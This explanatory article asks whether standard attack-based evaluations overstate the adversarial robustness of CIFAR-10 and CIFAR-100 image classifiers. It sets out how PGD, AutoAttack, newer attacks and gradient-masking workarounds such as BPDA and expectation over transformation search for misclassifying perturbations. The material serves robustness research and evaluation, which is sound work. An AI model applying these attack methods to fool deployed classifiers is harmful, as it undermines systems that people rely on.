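# Do pointwise evaluations overestimate the robustness of image classifiers? The evidence from stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

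## What robust accuracy measures, and the claim that it is too high

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. A classifier with high clean accuracy can still be easy to fool on purpose. An attacker can often use the network itself to work out small changes to the pixel values that turn a right answer into a wrong one, while the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the alteration an adversarial perturbation.

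Robust accuracy, the usual measure of how well a classifier resists deliberate changes to its input, is the share of test images it still labels correctly after an attack has altered each one by at most a fixed amount. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that figures obtained this way make classifiers look safer than they are. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what robust accuracy is supposed to measure.

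### The images and the permitted changes

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each collection holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing, so each test image accounts for a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten classes that are hard to confuse, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 1,000 test images each. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes with 100 test images each, and some are similar, such as maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, so labelling a maple "oak" lowers it as much as labelling a maple "tank".

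Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes an image a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is then another list of 3,072 numbers, added to the first, and a norm expresses its size as a single number. Two norms dominate this literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

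The maximum norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any one value in the image. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. The limit on the norm is called the perturbation radius, written ε. For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used the field's established radii of 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm.

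The first limit, 8/255, lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight brightness levels out of 255. Changing every value by the full eight levels gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit of 0.5. Under the Euclidean limit, an attacker can change every value equally by only about 2.3 levels, or change a single value by half the entire range. Robust accuracy at 8/255 and robust accuracy at 0.5 therefore measure different things, and a classifier's score on one cannot stand in for its score on the other.

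The radius has to be small enough that no allowed change alters an image's correct label. Croce and colleagues give this as the reason for the established values. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so accuracy at that radius is meaningless.

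A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. A norm and a radius define the allowed changes. Nearly all the work relevant here makes the "white-box" assumption that the attacker knows the network completely, including every weight.

### A figure that can only err upwards

Write $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the test images, $y_i$ for the correct label of image $x_i$, and $C(x)$ for the label that the classifier returns. Pointwise robust accuracy at radius ε is

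$$A(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\,C(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \text{ and } x_i+\delta\in[0,1]^{3072}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. At ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy, and its value never rises as ε grows. "Pointwise" means that the limit ε applies to each image separately, so how much an attacker changes one image doesn't affect how much they may change another.

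The difficulty is in the words "for every". Even among pictures that an ordinary image file can store, a single CIFAR image may have something like 10 to the power 3,780 neighbours within 8/255. No one can try them all, and there is no general shortcut: Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. What evaluators do instead is search. An attack takes an image $x_i$ and returns its best attempt, $x_i^{\text{adv}}$, inside the permitted region, and the evaluator reports

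$$\hat A(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\,C(x_i^{\text{adv}})=y_i\big]\ \ge\ A(\varepsilon).$$

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on true pointwise robust accuracy. If the attack finds a misclassified picture within the radius, the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier. If the attack finds nothing, either no such picture exists or the search missed it, and the evaluation counts the image as a success in both cases. A better attack can therefore only lower the figure towards the true value.

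How loose the bound can be is visible in the figures that Mądry and colleagues published for one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist attack. The network and the radius (8/255, maximum norm) are the same in every row:

| What the attacker did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.3% |
| Seven-step search on a copy of the network with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Seven-step search on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
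| One step on the network itself | 56.1% |
| Seven-step search on the network itself | 50.0% |
| Twenty-step search on the network itself | 45.8% |

An evaluator who had stopped at the second row would have reported that attacks barely reduce the network's accuracy. All five attacked figures are valid upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy, which is unknown, and only the lowest is very useful. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of initially correct images that the attack makes the network misclassify. For the last row, this rate is about 47.5%, because the denominator leaves out the images that the network already got wrong.

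Certification methods provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. They prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the label of a given image, so the share of images with such a proof cannot exceed the true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left these bounds out of their benchmark because they are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification. In practice, the published number is nearly always an upper bound, reported without a useful lower bound.

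### How an attack searches

An attacker wants the classifier to make a mistake, but the error count stays constant as the pixels change and then jumps, so it can't be used to tell which small changes bring an error closer. Attacks instead use a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the classifier gets closer to an error. They change the pixels step by step to increase this loss, staying inside the permitted region.

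Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to carry out that search. The name comes from minimisation, but the attack increases the loss. In the maximum norm, it works as follows.

1. Start from the original image $x$, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the 3,072 input values. For each value, the gradient's sign tells the attacker whether to raise or lower it.
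3. Move every value by a fixed step α in its indicated direction.
4. Project back into the permitted region: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to its edge.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then check whether the label has changed.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection in step 4,

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x L\big(x^{(t)},y\big)\Big).$$

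The search uses only the sign of the gradient because, when the limit applies to each value separately, moving every value by the full step raises the loss fastest, to a first approximation, however small some entries of the gradient are. In the Euclidean norm, the best step is along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε. The one-step attack in the table, the fast gradient sign method, is steps 2 and 3 alone with α = ε. For the seven- and twenty-step searches, Mądry and colleagues used steps of two brightness levels, so four steps in a constant direction take a value from the centre of the permitted region to its edge, which leaves the remaining steps for changing direction.

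PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss higher ones, but Mądry and colleagues found good evidence that this might not matter much. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended in many different places, yet their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher maxima could exist where such an attack would not find them.

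Later trouble came mostly from the loss and the step size. The usual loss is cross-entropy. A network computes one score per class, its logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and picks the class with the highest. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}.$$

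Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain how this can make an attack fail. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum, with weight $p_y-1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for each of the others. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all these weights are close to zero. If the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the network gives that class a probability of about 0.84, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all three logits by 100 changes no decisions, but it shrinks the weights to around $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the classifier looks robust even though its errors are where they were before. Croce and Hein saw this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradients vanished in almost every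 coordinate, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective.

Their remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. Dividing by another difference of logits cancels any common scale, so the example above gives −2/3 both before and after the multiplication. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly labelled image and becomes positive only when another class is ahead. A targeted variant replaces the closest rival with a class of the attacker's choosing and adjusts the denominator to match.

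Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 networks trained for robustness in the maximum norm. In the configuration that most often did best, average accuracy under attack was 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss, so the choice of loss accounted for more than four points of apparent robustness. On networks trained for the Euclidean norm, the two losses gave almost the same results.

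Le and colleagues emphasize another weakness of cross-entropy in the latest version of their paper. A higher loss does not always mean that the attacker is closer to an error, and no rescaling fixes this. Suppose a network with ten classes spreads its probability almost evenly but puts the correct class slightly ahead. Its answer is right, but its loss is near log 10, about 2.30. If the network instead splits nearly all its probability between the correct class and one slightly stronger rival, its answer is wrong, but its loss is only about log 2, or 0.69. An attack that keeps only the point with the highest cross-entropy could in principle discard the misclassified point and return one that the network classifies correctly.

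Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence. An attack such as PGD alters the training images, and the network is trained to label the altered versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as $\min_\theta \mathbb E\big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$, which means choosing the network's weights θ to minimise the average worst-case loss. Croce and Hein found that the most robust networks they tested were trained with variants of this method.

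### What Le and colleagues claimed

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, concluded that existing evaluations "significantly underestimate vulnerability by considering only point-wise perturbations". The second, from February 2026, named AutoAttack and RobustBench as overestimating robustness. AutoAttack is the standard set of four attacks, and RobustBench is the public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under it. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The abstract of the third version, dated 21 October 2026, no longer contains the claim about AutoAttack and RobustBench. It leads with the mismatch between surrogate losses and errors, and with the low accuracies that the new attacks reach.

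"Point-wise" in that sentence means that each image has its own separate limit. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* uses the word the same way for its "pointwise adversary", which perturbs each sample independently. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) use it differently in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. They criticize papers for reporting "point-wise accuracy", meaning accuracy at one or a few chosen radii, and argue that a curve over all radii would be more informative. Their finding that which of two defences looks stronger can depend on the radius supports this. An evaluator could fully address their criticism by reporting the whole curve, while still giving each image its own separate limit.

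The claim of overestimation still runs together two possible faults. Le and colleagues replace the separate limits with a single limit on the average change across the test set, so that some images may move further than ε if others move less. Call accuracy under the worst such attack $A_W(\varepsilon)$. The distance between a published figure and this new one then splits into two parts:

$$\hat A(\varepsilon)-A_W(\varepsilon)=\underbrace{\big[\hat A(\varepsilon)-A(\varepsilon)\big]}_{\text{errors the search missed}}+\underbrace{\big[A(\varepsilon)-A_W(\varepsilon)\big]}_{\text{errors only the looser limit permits}}$$

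The first part concerns whether the standard attacks miss errors that lie within ε of the original images. If they miss many, the published figures are too high even under the existing threat model. Researchers can test this by running stronger attacks with the same ε.

The other part raises the question of whether a separate limit for each image is too narrow a description of what an attacker can do. Searching better for attacks cannot answer this. If no image moves further than ε, the average change cannot exceed ε either, so the average limit permits every attack that the pointwise limit permits. $A_W(\varepsilon)$ can therefore never be higher than $A(\varepsilon)$, whatever the classifier. A lower figure under the average limit does not show that AutoAttack missed anything. It is relevant to the claim only if the average limit describes something that a real attacker could do, or that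 a user of the classifier has reason to fear.

The average limit is a limit on a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. This term also has two uses. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) apply the distance within a single image, measuring how much brightness moves and how far it travels across the picture. Shifting a whole image one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure but can be a very large one in the maximum norm. With a limit equivalent to moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, they cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Their attack still gives every image its own limit, so it is pointwise in Le and colleagues' sense. Le and colleagues apply the distance to the whole test set, treating each image as a unit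 of mass and measuring how far its pixel values shift.

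## The standard attacks, and how much newer ones find at the same radius

On CIFAR networks with ordinary adversarial training, newer attacks typically find fewer than twenty more errors per 10,000 images than the standard attacks do at the usual radius ε. The first part of the gap, $\hat A(\varepsilon)-A(\varepsilon)$, therefore looks small for these networks, although attacks can only give a lower bound on it. How far to trust this result depends on how the attacks search and how much they have in common.

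### The four searches in AutoAttack

Defence papers kept reporting robust accuracies from attacks with badly chosen settings, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a test that nobody would have to tune. Two of its four parts use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

A fixed step size can go wrong in both directions. With large steps the search keeps jumping over good points, and with small ones it never gets far from its start. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven different step sizes, the loss mostly levelled off early, so a high iteration count says little about an attack's strength. Auto-PGD begins with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. With 100 iterations at 8/255, it works like this:

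1. The initial step size is 2ε, or sixteen brightness levels, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range of a pixel value.
2. Each iteration takes an ordinary PGD step and projects the result. The search then moves three quarters of the way to that point, adds a quarter of its previous movement, and projects again.
3. At iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87 and 93, the algorithm reviews its progress. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the last review and that review left the step size unchanged.
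4. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point it has found.

If every review halves the step size, the final steps are an eighth of a brightness level. Reviews are proportionally further apart in a longer run, so the attack explores for longer before its steps become small.

On the 43 networks that Croce and Hein used to compare losses, Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by 0.84 points more than the best common setting of fixed-step PGD when it used cross-entropy, and by 1.94 points more when it used DLR. Improving the step sizes lowered accuracy less than changing the loss did.

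The first part of AutoAttack is a single run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The second part runs Auto-PGD nine times per image with the targeted DLR loss, each time aiming at one particular wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. An untargeted search moves toward whichever wrong class is closest at each step, and it can spend all its iterations on one that seems close but cannot be reached within ε. Fixing the targets makes the search try other classes too. The targeted version did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR and ImageNet networks. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out ninety on CIFAR-100.

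The third part, FAB ("fast adaptive boundary"), looks for the smallest change that produces an error, rather than raising a loss within a fixed radius. AutoAttack counts a success if that change is no larger than ε. FAB treats the network as linear around the current point, which makes the boundary between the correct class and a target class flat. It moves towards the nearest point on that estimated boundary, moves back towards the original image, and repeats. AutoAttack uses nine targets here as well. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at every iteration, which takes too much computation with a hundred classes.

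Square Attack, the last part, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image, checks the scores the network returns, and keeps a change if it helps, making up to 5,000 tries per image. It is meant to catch networks whose gradients point a search in useless directions.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, since one misclassified version within ε is enough to show that it is not robust. Attacks with similar scores may succeed on different images, so the combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack.

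The table below gives Croce and Hein's results for five networks with fairly conventional adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues trained theirs with extra images, and Hendrycks and colleagues started from networks pre-trained on other data. The other two are from Mądry and colleagues and from Rice and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in per cent at 8/255 in the maximum norm.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Defence paper's own figure |
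|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Hendrycks, CIFAR-10 | 87.11 | 57.23 | 54.94 | 55.27 | 61.99 | 54.92 | 57.4 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Hendrycks, CIFAR-100 | 59.23 | 33.02 | 28.48 | 28.74 | 34.26 | 28.42 | 33.5 |
| Rice, CIFAR-100 | 53.83 | 20.57 | 18.98 | 19.24 | 23.57 | 18.95 | 28.1 |

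Targeted DLR finds nearly all the errors that the four attacks find on these networks. The other three together add between 1 and 24 errors per 10,000 images. They are included for less ordinary networks. Across all the deterministic defences that Croce and Hein tested, cross-entropy, FAB and Square each fell more than 50 points short of the best attack at least once, while targeted DLR always came within 12 points of it.

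The last two columns show that AutoAttack lowered the published figures for these five networks by 2.5 to 9.2 points. Later attacks have lowered them further, but by far less.

### What RobustBench admits and how it measures

RobustBench is where most of these comparisons take place, and its entry rules affect how reliable AutoAttack looks there. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier:

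- those whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, for instance because they round the input to a few levels;
- those that use randomness, and so may label the same image differently from one run to the next;
- those that run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image, which makes gradients very expensive or impossible to compute.

Defences of these kinds often make gradient-based attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust, and no standard attack works well on all of them. Excluding them is sensible for a leaderboard, but it means that AutoAttack's good record on RobustBench partly reflects the choice of networks. That record doesn't show that AutoAttack works as well on the excluded defences.

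The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the figures in a defence's paper. They require a public paper and the network's weights, and mark an entry as unverified if the weights are missing. AutoAttack's four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. This saves time without changing what counts as a success.

Alongside the AutoAttack figure, RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, including attacks that outsiders designed for one particular network. The software also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack does not use gradients, so it should not normally beat attacks that do, and such a result suggests that the gradients are misleading. Only one entry had this warning in 2021. Croce and colleagues also said they would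 replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently did better with a similar amount of computation.

### What the later attacks change

Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), introduced in 2022, picks starting points using directions that worked on earlier images. It also stops early on images where it seems unlikely to succeed and uses the saved iterations on the rest.

Gao and colleagues' minimum-margin attack, from the same year, is designed to be reliable while using little computation. It ranks the wrong classes and targets only the most promising few, so the computation does not grow with the number of classes. For reliability, it evaluates each altered image by the margin between the correct class and the target class.

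The probability margin attack of Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, changes the loss. Earlier margin losses compare the logits of the correct class $y$ and its strongest rival $j$. This one compares their probabilities, $p_y-p_j$. Both margins reach zero at the same point, where the label is about to change, but they steer the search differently on the way there. For any third class $k$,

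$$\frac{\partial\,(p_y-p_j)}{\partial z_k}=-\,p_k\,(p_y-p_j).$$

When an image is far from being misclassified, the attack can therefore make progress by raising the scores of other classes too, much as cross-entropy does. As the margin shrinks, this term disappears and the attack concentrates on the two classes that decide the label.

Like cross-entropy, the probability margin has a vanishing gradient when a network is almost certain of the correct class. That may seldom matter here, since Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained for the maximum norm are underconfident. Xie and colleagues report that their attack outperforms earlier individual attacks, which is easier than outperforming an ensemble such as AutoAttack. They used their attack to test adversarially trained ImageNet networks on a million images.

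Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, kept the existing attacks and automated the choice among them. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble $E$. Let $Q(E)$ be the share of a set of training images on which at least one attack in $E$ succeeds. At each round, AutoAE adds the attack $a$ and the number of iterations $t$ that maximise

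$$\frac{Q\big(E\cup\{(a,t)\}\big)-Q(E)}{t},$$

the number of newly broken images per iteration. An attack that breaks 300 more images in 32 iterations would beat one that breaks 500 more in 125. The process stops when no candidate breaks anything new, or when the next addition would take the total above 1,000 iterations.

Liu and colleagues prove that an ensemble chosen greedily in this way reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same candidates and the same total number of iterations. The guarantee holds because each extra attack adds less as the ensemble grows. It applies only to the network and images used to build the ensemble, and it does not cover errors that none of the candidates would find. The candidates were mostly familiar: Auto-PGD with both losses, FAB, and two older attacks that use logit margins, plus another for the Euclidean norm.

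Liu and colleagues built one attack ensemble for each norm, using two CIFAR-10 networks that ranked 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards. They applied the ensembles unchanged to 45 stronger or comparable defences, and for 29 of them found a lower accuracy than anyone had before. Reusing the ensembles is a fairer test than tuning an attack separately for each network, and the results show that AutoAttack's figures were not the lowest possible.

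### The gains at a fixed radius

The improvements are frequent but small. The A³ figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper by Le, Dao and colleagues, then titled *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*. The minimum-margin figures come from the October 2026 version. In the table, a negative number means the attack found more errors than AutoAttack.

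| Attack | Networks and radius | Difference from AutoAttack, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A³ | 7 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −0.04 to −0.16 on six, +0.04 on one |
| A³ | 3 on CIFAR-100, 8/255 | at most 0.07 lower |
| AutoAE | 20 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −0.01 to −0.46, median about −0.06 |
| AutoAE | 5 on CIFAR-100, 8/255 | −0.02 to −0.07 |
| AutoAE | 15 on CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | equal on eleven, −0.01 to −0.10 on three, −3.28 on one |
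| Minimum-margin | 1 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +0.47 |
| Minimum-margin | 1 on CIFAR-100, 8/255 | +0.22 |

A network by Rebuffi and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in January 2022. AutoAE lowered its robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.53%, and that of the CIFAR-100 leader, by Gowal and colleagues, from 36.88% to 36.86%. Among the twenty CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, only one neighbouring pair swapped ranks, so anyone using the leaderboard to choose a defence would have made nearly the same choice.

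Some of these differences are so small that chance may partly explain them. AutoAttack makes random choices, so two runs on the same network can give different results. Liu and colleagues report an AutoAttack accuracy of 25.32% for an ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of 52.92%, and Le and colleagues report 25.26% for what seems to be the same network. The gap is three images out of 5,000, similar in size to many of the gains in the table. The choice of test images has a larger effect. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about half a point.

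Two of Liu and colleagues' results would change this assessment if they were right. AutoAE reduced the accuracy of a Euclidean-norm network by Rice and colleagues to 64.40%, compared with 67.68% for AutoAttack, which is the 3.28-point drop in the table. Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble specifically for the leading network by Rebuffi and colleagues, and they reported an accuracy of 46.3%, twenty points below every other figure for that network.

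The second result is hard to believe. The special ensemble ran four attacks for a total of 664 iterations. Two were Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and FAB, which AutoAttack already includes, and a third was a targeted margin attack of the kind in the general ensemble. The fourth, an older logit-margin attack, would therefore have had to find most of some 2,000 errors that all the other attacks had missed. A mistake in the evaluation seems more likely. Neither result appears to have been independently confirmed, and neither should carry much weight until it is. Anyone with the altered images could check them in minutes.

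AutoAttack leaves somewhat more room for improvement on ImageNet. On five networks at 4/255, AutoAE found robust accuracies 0.18 to 1.44 points lower than AutoAttack did. This may be partly because AutoAttack targets only nine classes, less than one per cent of ImageNet's wrong classes. CIFAR-100 shows no such effect, even though AutoAttack targets only nine of its 99 wrong classes.

Le and colleagues also tested their own attack, the Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA), at the ordinary radius. In the February version it found more errors than single runs of Auto-PGD in most rows, but it did not beat AutoAttack on CIFAR. That version's claim that WDA "consistently" finds stronger adversarial examples than state-of-the-art methods is too strong for the comparison at equal radius.

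### Accuracy for the time spent

Later attacks have improved speed much more than accuracy. In October 2026, Le and colleagues compared several attacks on one ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, for each dataset. All runs used a single H100 graphics processor, and every altered image had to stay within 8/255 of the original. Le and colleagues designed "nearby-error search" to find errors close to the original image.

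| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.59% | | 65.45% | |
| Nearby-error search | 58.60% | 4 min | 29.99% | 4 min |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 58.39% | 5 min | 33.55% | 5 min |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 57.61% | 5 min | 28.85% | 5 min |
| Minimum-margin | 56.01% | 2 min | 27.90% | 2 min |
| AutoAttack | 55.54% | 104 min | 27.68% | 45 min |

The minimum-margin attack caused about 98% as many errors as AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 99% as many on CIFAR-100, in a small fraction of the time. The running times probably include extra runs at four times the radius, which Le and colleagues needed for other experiments, so the ratio between the two attacks' times is more informative than the times in minutes.

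AutoAttack still finds more errors than the minimum-margin attack, but it takes much longer because it spends most of its time on images it never breaks. An image that survives goes through all four of its attacks, whereas one broken by the first attack needs only a short run. This would explain why AutoAttack took less than half as long on CIFAR-100, where about half as many images survived. The minimum-margin attack is clearly better for comparing many versions of a defence during development. For a published figure, AutoAttack is worth the extra hour and a half, because the minimum-margin attack misses 47 errors in 10,000 images.

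### What agreement among attacks can establish

Several searches that appear independent stop at almost the same number. On the Carmon network, AutoAE reached 59.38%, the same figure that a team using another automated method had reached with a sequence of attacks built for that network alone. On a public leaderboard for attacks against a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, the best three attacks were within 0.07 points of one another in 2021. If a slightly better search could still find many more errors within the radius, these results would probably differ more.

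However, most of these searches are similar. Both forms of Auto-PGD, FAB, the two margin attacks, A³ and AutoAE all follow gradients of the same network, and most start at or near the original image. They could all miss an error in a region that the gradients lead away from, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated methods would be. Croce and colleagues raise the related concern that some attacks may have become specialised to the Mądry network, because researchers have tested attacks on it so often.

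Square Attack is the only part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, so its results give a rough check on how many vulnerable images the gradient-based attacks miss. On the Carmon network, Square broke 2,306 images, and Auto-PGD with targeted DLR broke all but at most one of these. If the images Square broke are a random sample of the vulnerable ones, the gradient-based search missed almost none.

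But Square broke 710 fewer images than AutoAttack as a whole, and those it did break are presumably the easier ones rather than a random sample. An image whose only errors lie in a small pocket near the edge of the permitted region is hard for both gradient-based and random search. The overlap is good evidence that gradients work on this network in general, but weaker evidence that they work on a few hundred hard images.

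Le and colleagues' October experiment is another partial check, this time starting from outside the permitted region. They ran each attack again at 4ε and, wherever it found an error, searched for a closer one by repeatedly halving the distance along the straight line back to the original image. With AutoAttack, this search found no errors within ε on images where the ordinary attack had failed, for any of the three networks. The check covers only one line per altered image and relies on the same attacks for its starting points.

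Only a proof can show that an image has no error within the radius, but exact verification methods do not scale to networks of this size. Methods that need less compute usually fail to certify many of the images on which AutoAttack finds no error, so it remains unknown whether those images have one.

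## Cases where the standard attacks were badly wrong

In 2024, researchers used an attack designed for one CIFAR-10 defence to cut its robust accuracy from 61.8% under AutoAttack to 10.9%, at the same radius of 8/255. Overestimates this large mostly come from gradient masking, where the gradient near an image does not point towards the misclassified versions within ε. This happened in the network whose large logits made the gradient round to zero. Rounding, randomness and long computations inside the classifier can also mask gradients, and changing the loss does not fix those cases.

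### How masking works

Consider a classifier whose input is a single pixel value. Let $x$ be the change to that value in brightness levels, with up to eight levels allowed in either direction. Let $m(x)$ be the correct class's lead over its closest rival, so the classifier makes an error when $m(x)$ is below zero. Here are three versions of such a classifier:

$$m_{\text{smooth}}(x)=6-x,\qquad m_{\text{stepped}}(x)=6-4\Big\lfloor \tfrac{x}{4}+\tfrac12\Big\rfloor,\qquad m_{\text{noisy}}(x)=6-x+1.5\sin(2x+\varphi).$$

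All three are right at $x=0$ and wrong at $x=8$. In the smooth version, the gradient is −1 everywhere, so PGD keeps increasing $x$ and finds an error once $x$ passes 6.

The stepped version rounds $x$ to the nearest multiple of four before classifying. Its errors still begin at 6, but the lead is constant between jumps, so the gradient at the original image is zero. PGD therefore has no direction to follow, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

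In the noisy version, the classifier draws a new random φ every time it runs. The gradient, $-1+3\cos(2x+\varphi)$, has the wrong sign for 39% of draws, so an attack with few steps can easily move back and forth near its starting point.

Attackers can work around both problems. On the stepped version, they can compare points further apart. The lead is 10 at $x=-3$ and 2 at $x=3$, so increasing $x$ must help. They can also run the classifier unchanged but compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and here it restores the gradient of −1. On the noisy version, they can average the gradient over many draws of φ, which is called expectation over transformation. An average of 20 gradients has the wrong sign about 2% of the time.

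An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator has fitted to a particular defence, often with tools like these.

### Defences that fell from 2018 onwards

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) called the difference between a model's true risk and the risk an attack measures "obscurity". When the risk is the error rate, obscurity equals the gap $\hat A(\varepsilon)-A(\varepsilon)$. They attacked published defences with SPSA, which needs no gradients. SPSA compares the loss after adding a random pattern of equal-sized steps to the image with the loss after subtracting that pattern from the image. Averaging many such comparisons gives a direction based on changes of finite size, like the comparison of $x=-3$ with $x=3$.

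PixelDefend uses a generative model to shift each image towards the kind seen in training before classifying it. This shift is a long optimisation, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through it. The strongest of the original attacks therefore created adversarial images for the undefended network and reused them against PixelDefend, which kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An SPSA attack on the whole system reduced this to about 10%.

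Some failures did not involve masked gradients. A denoising defence for ImageNet that had won a public competition kept 75% accuracy at 2/255 when the attack targeted only the classifier behind the denoiser. The denoiser and classifier together formed an ordinary differentiable network, and running PGD on the combined network reduced accuracy to 0%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that masked gradients were common among the defences of the time. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading AI conferences and broke them with properly designed adaptive attacks, according to *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021).

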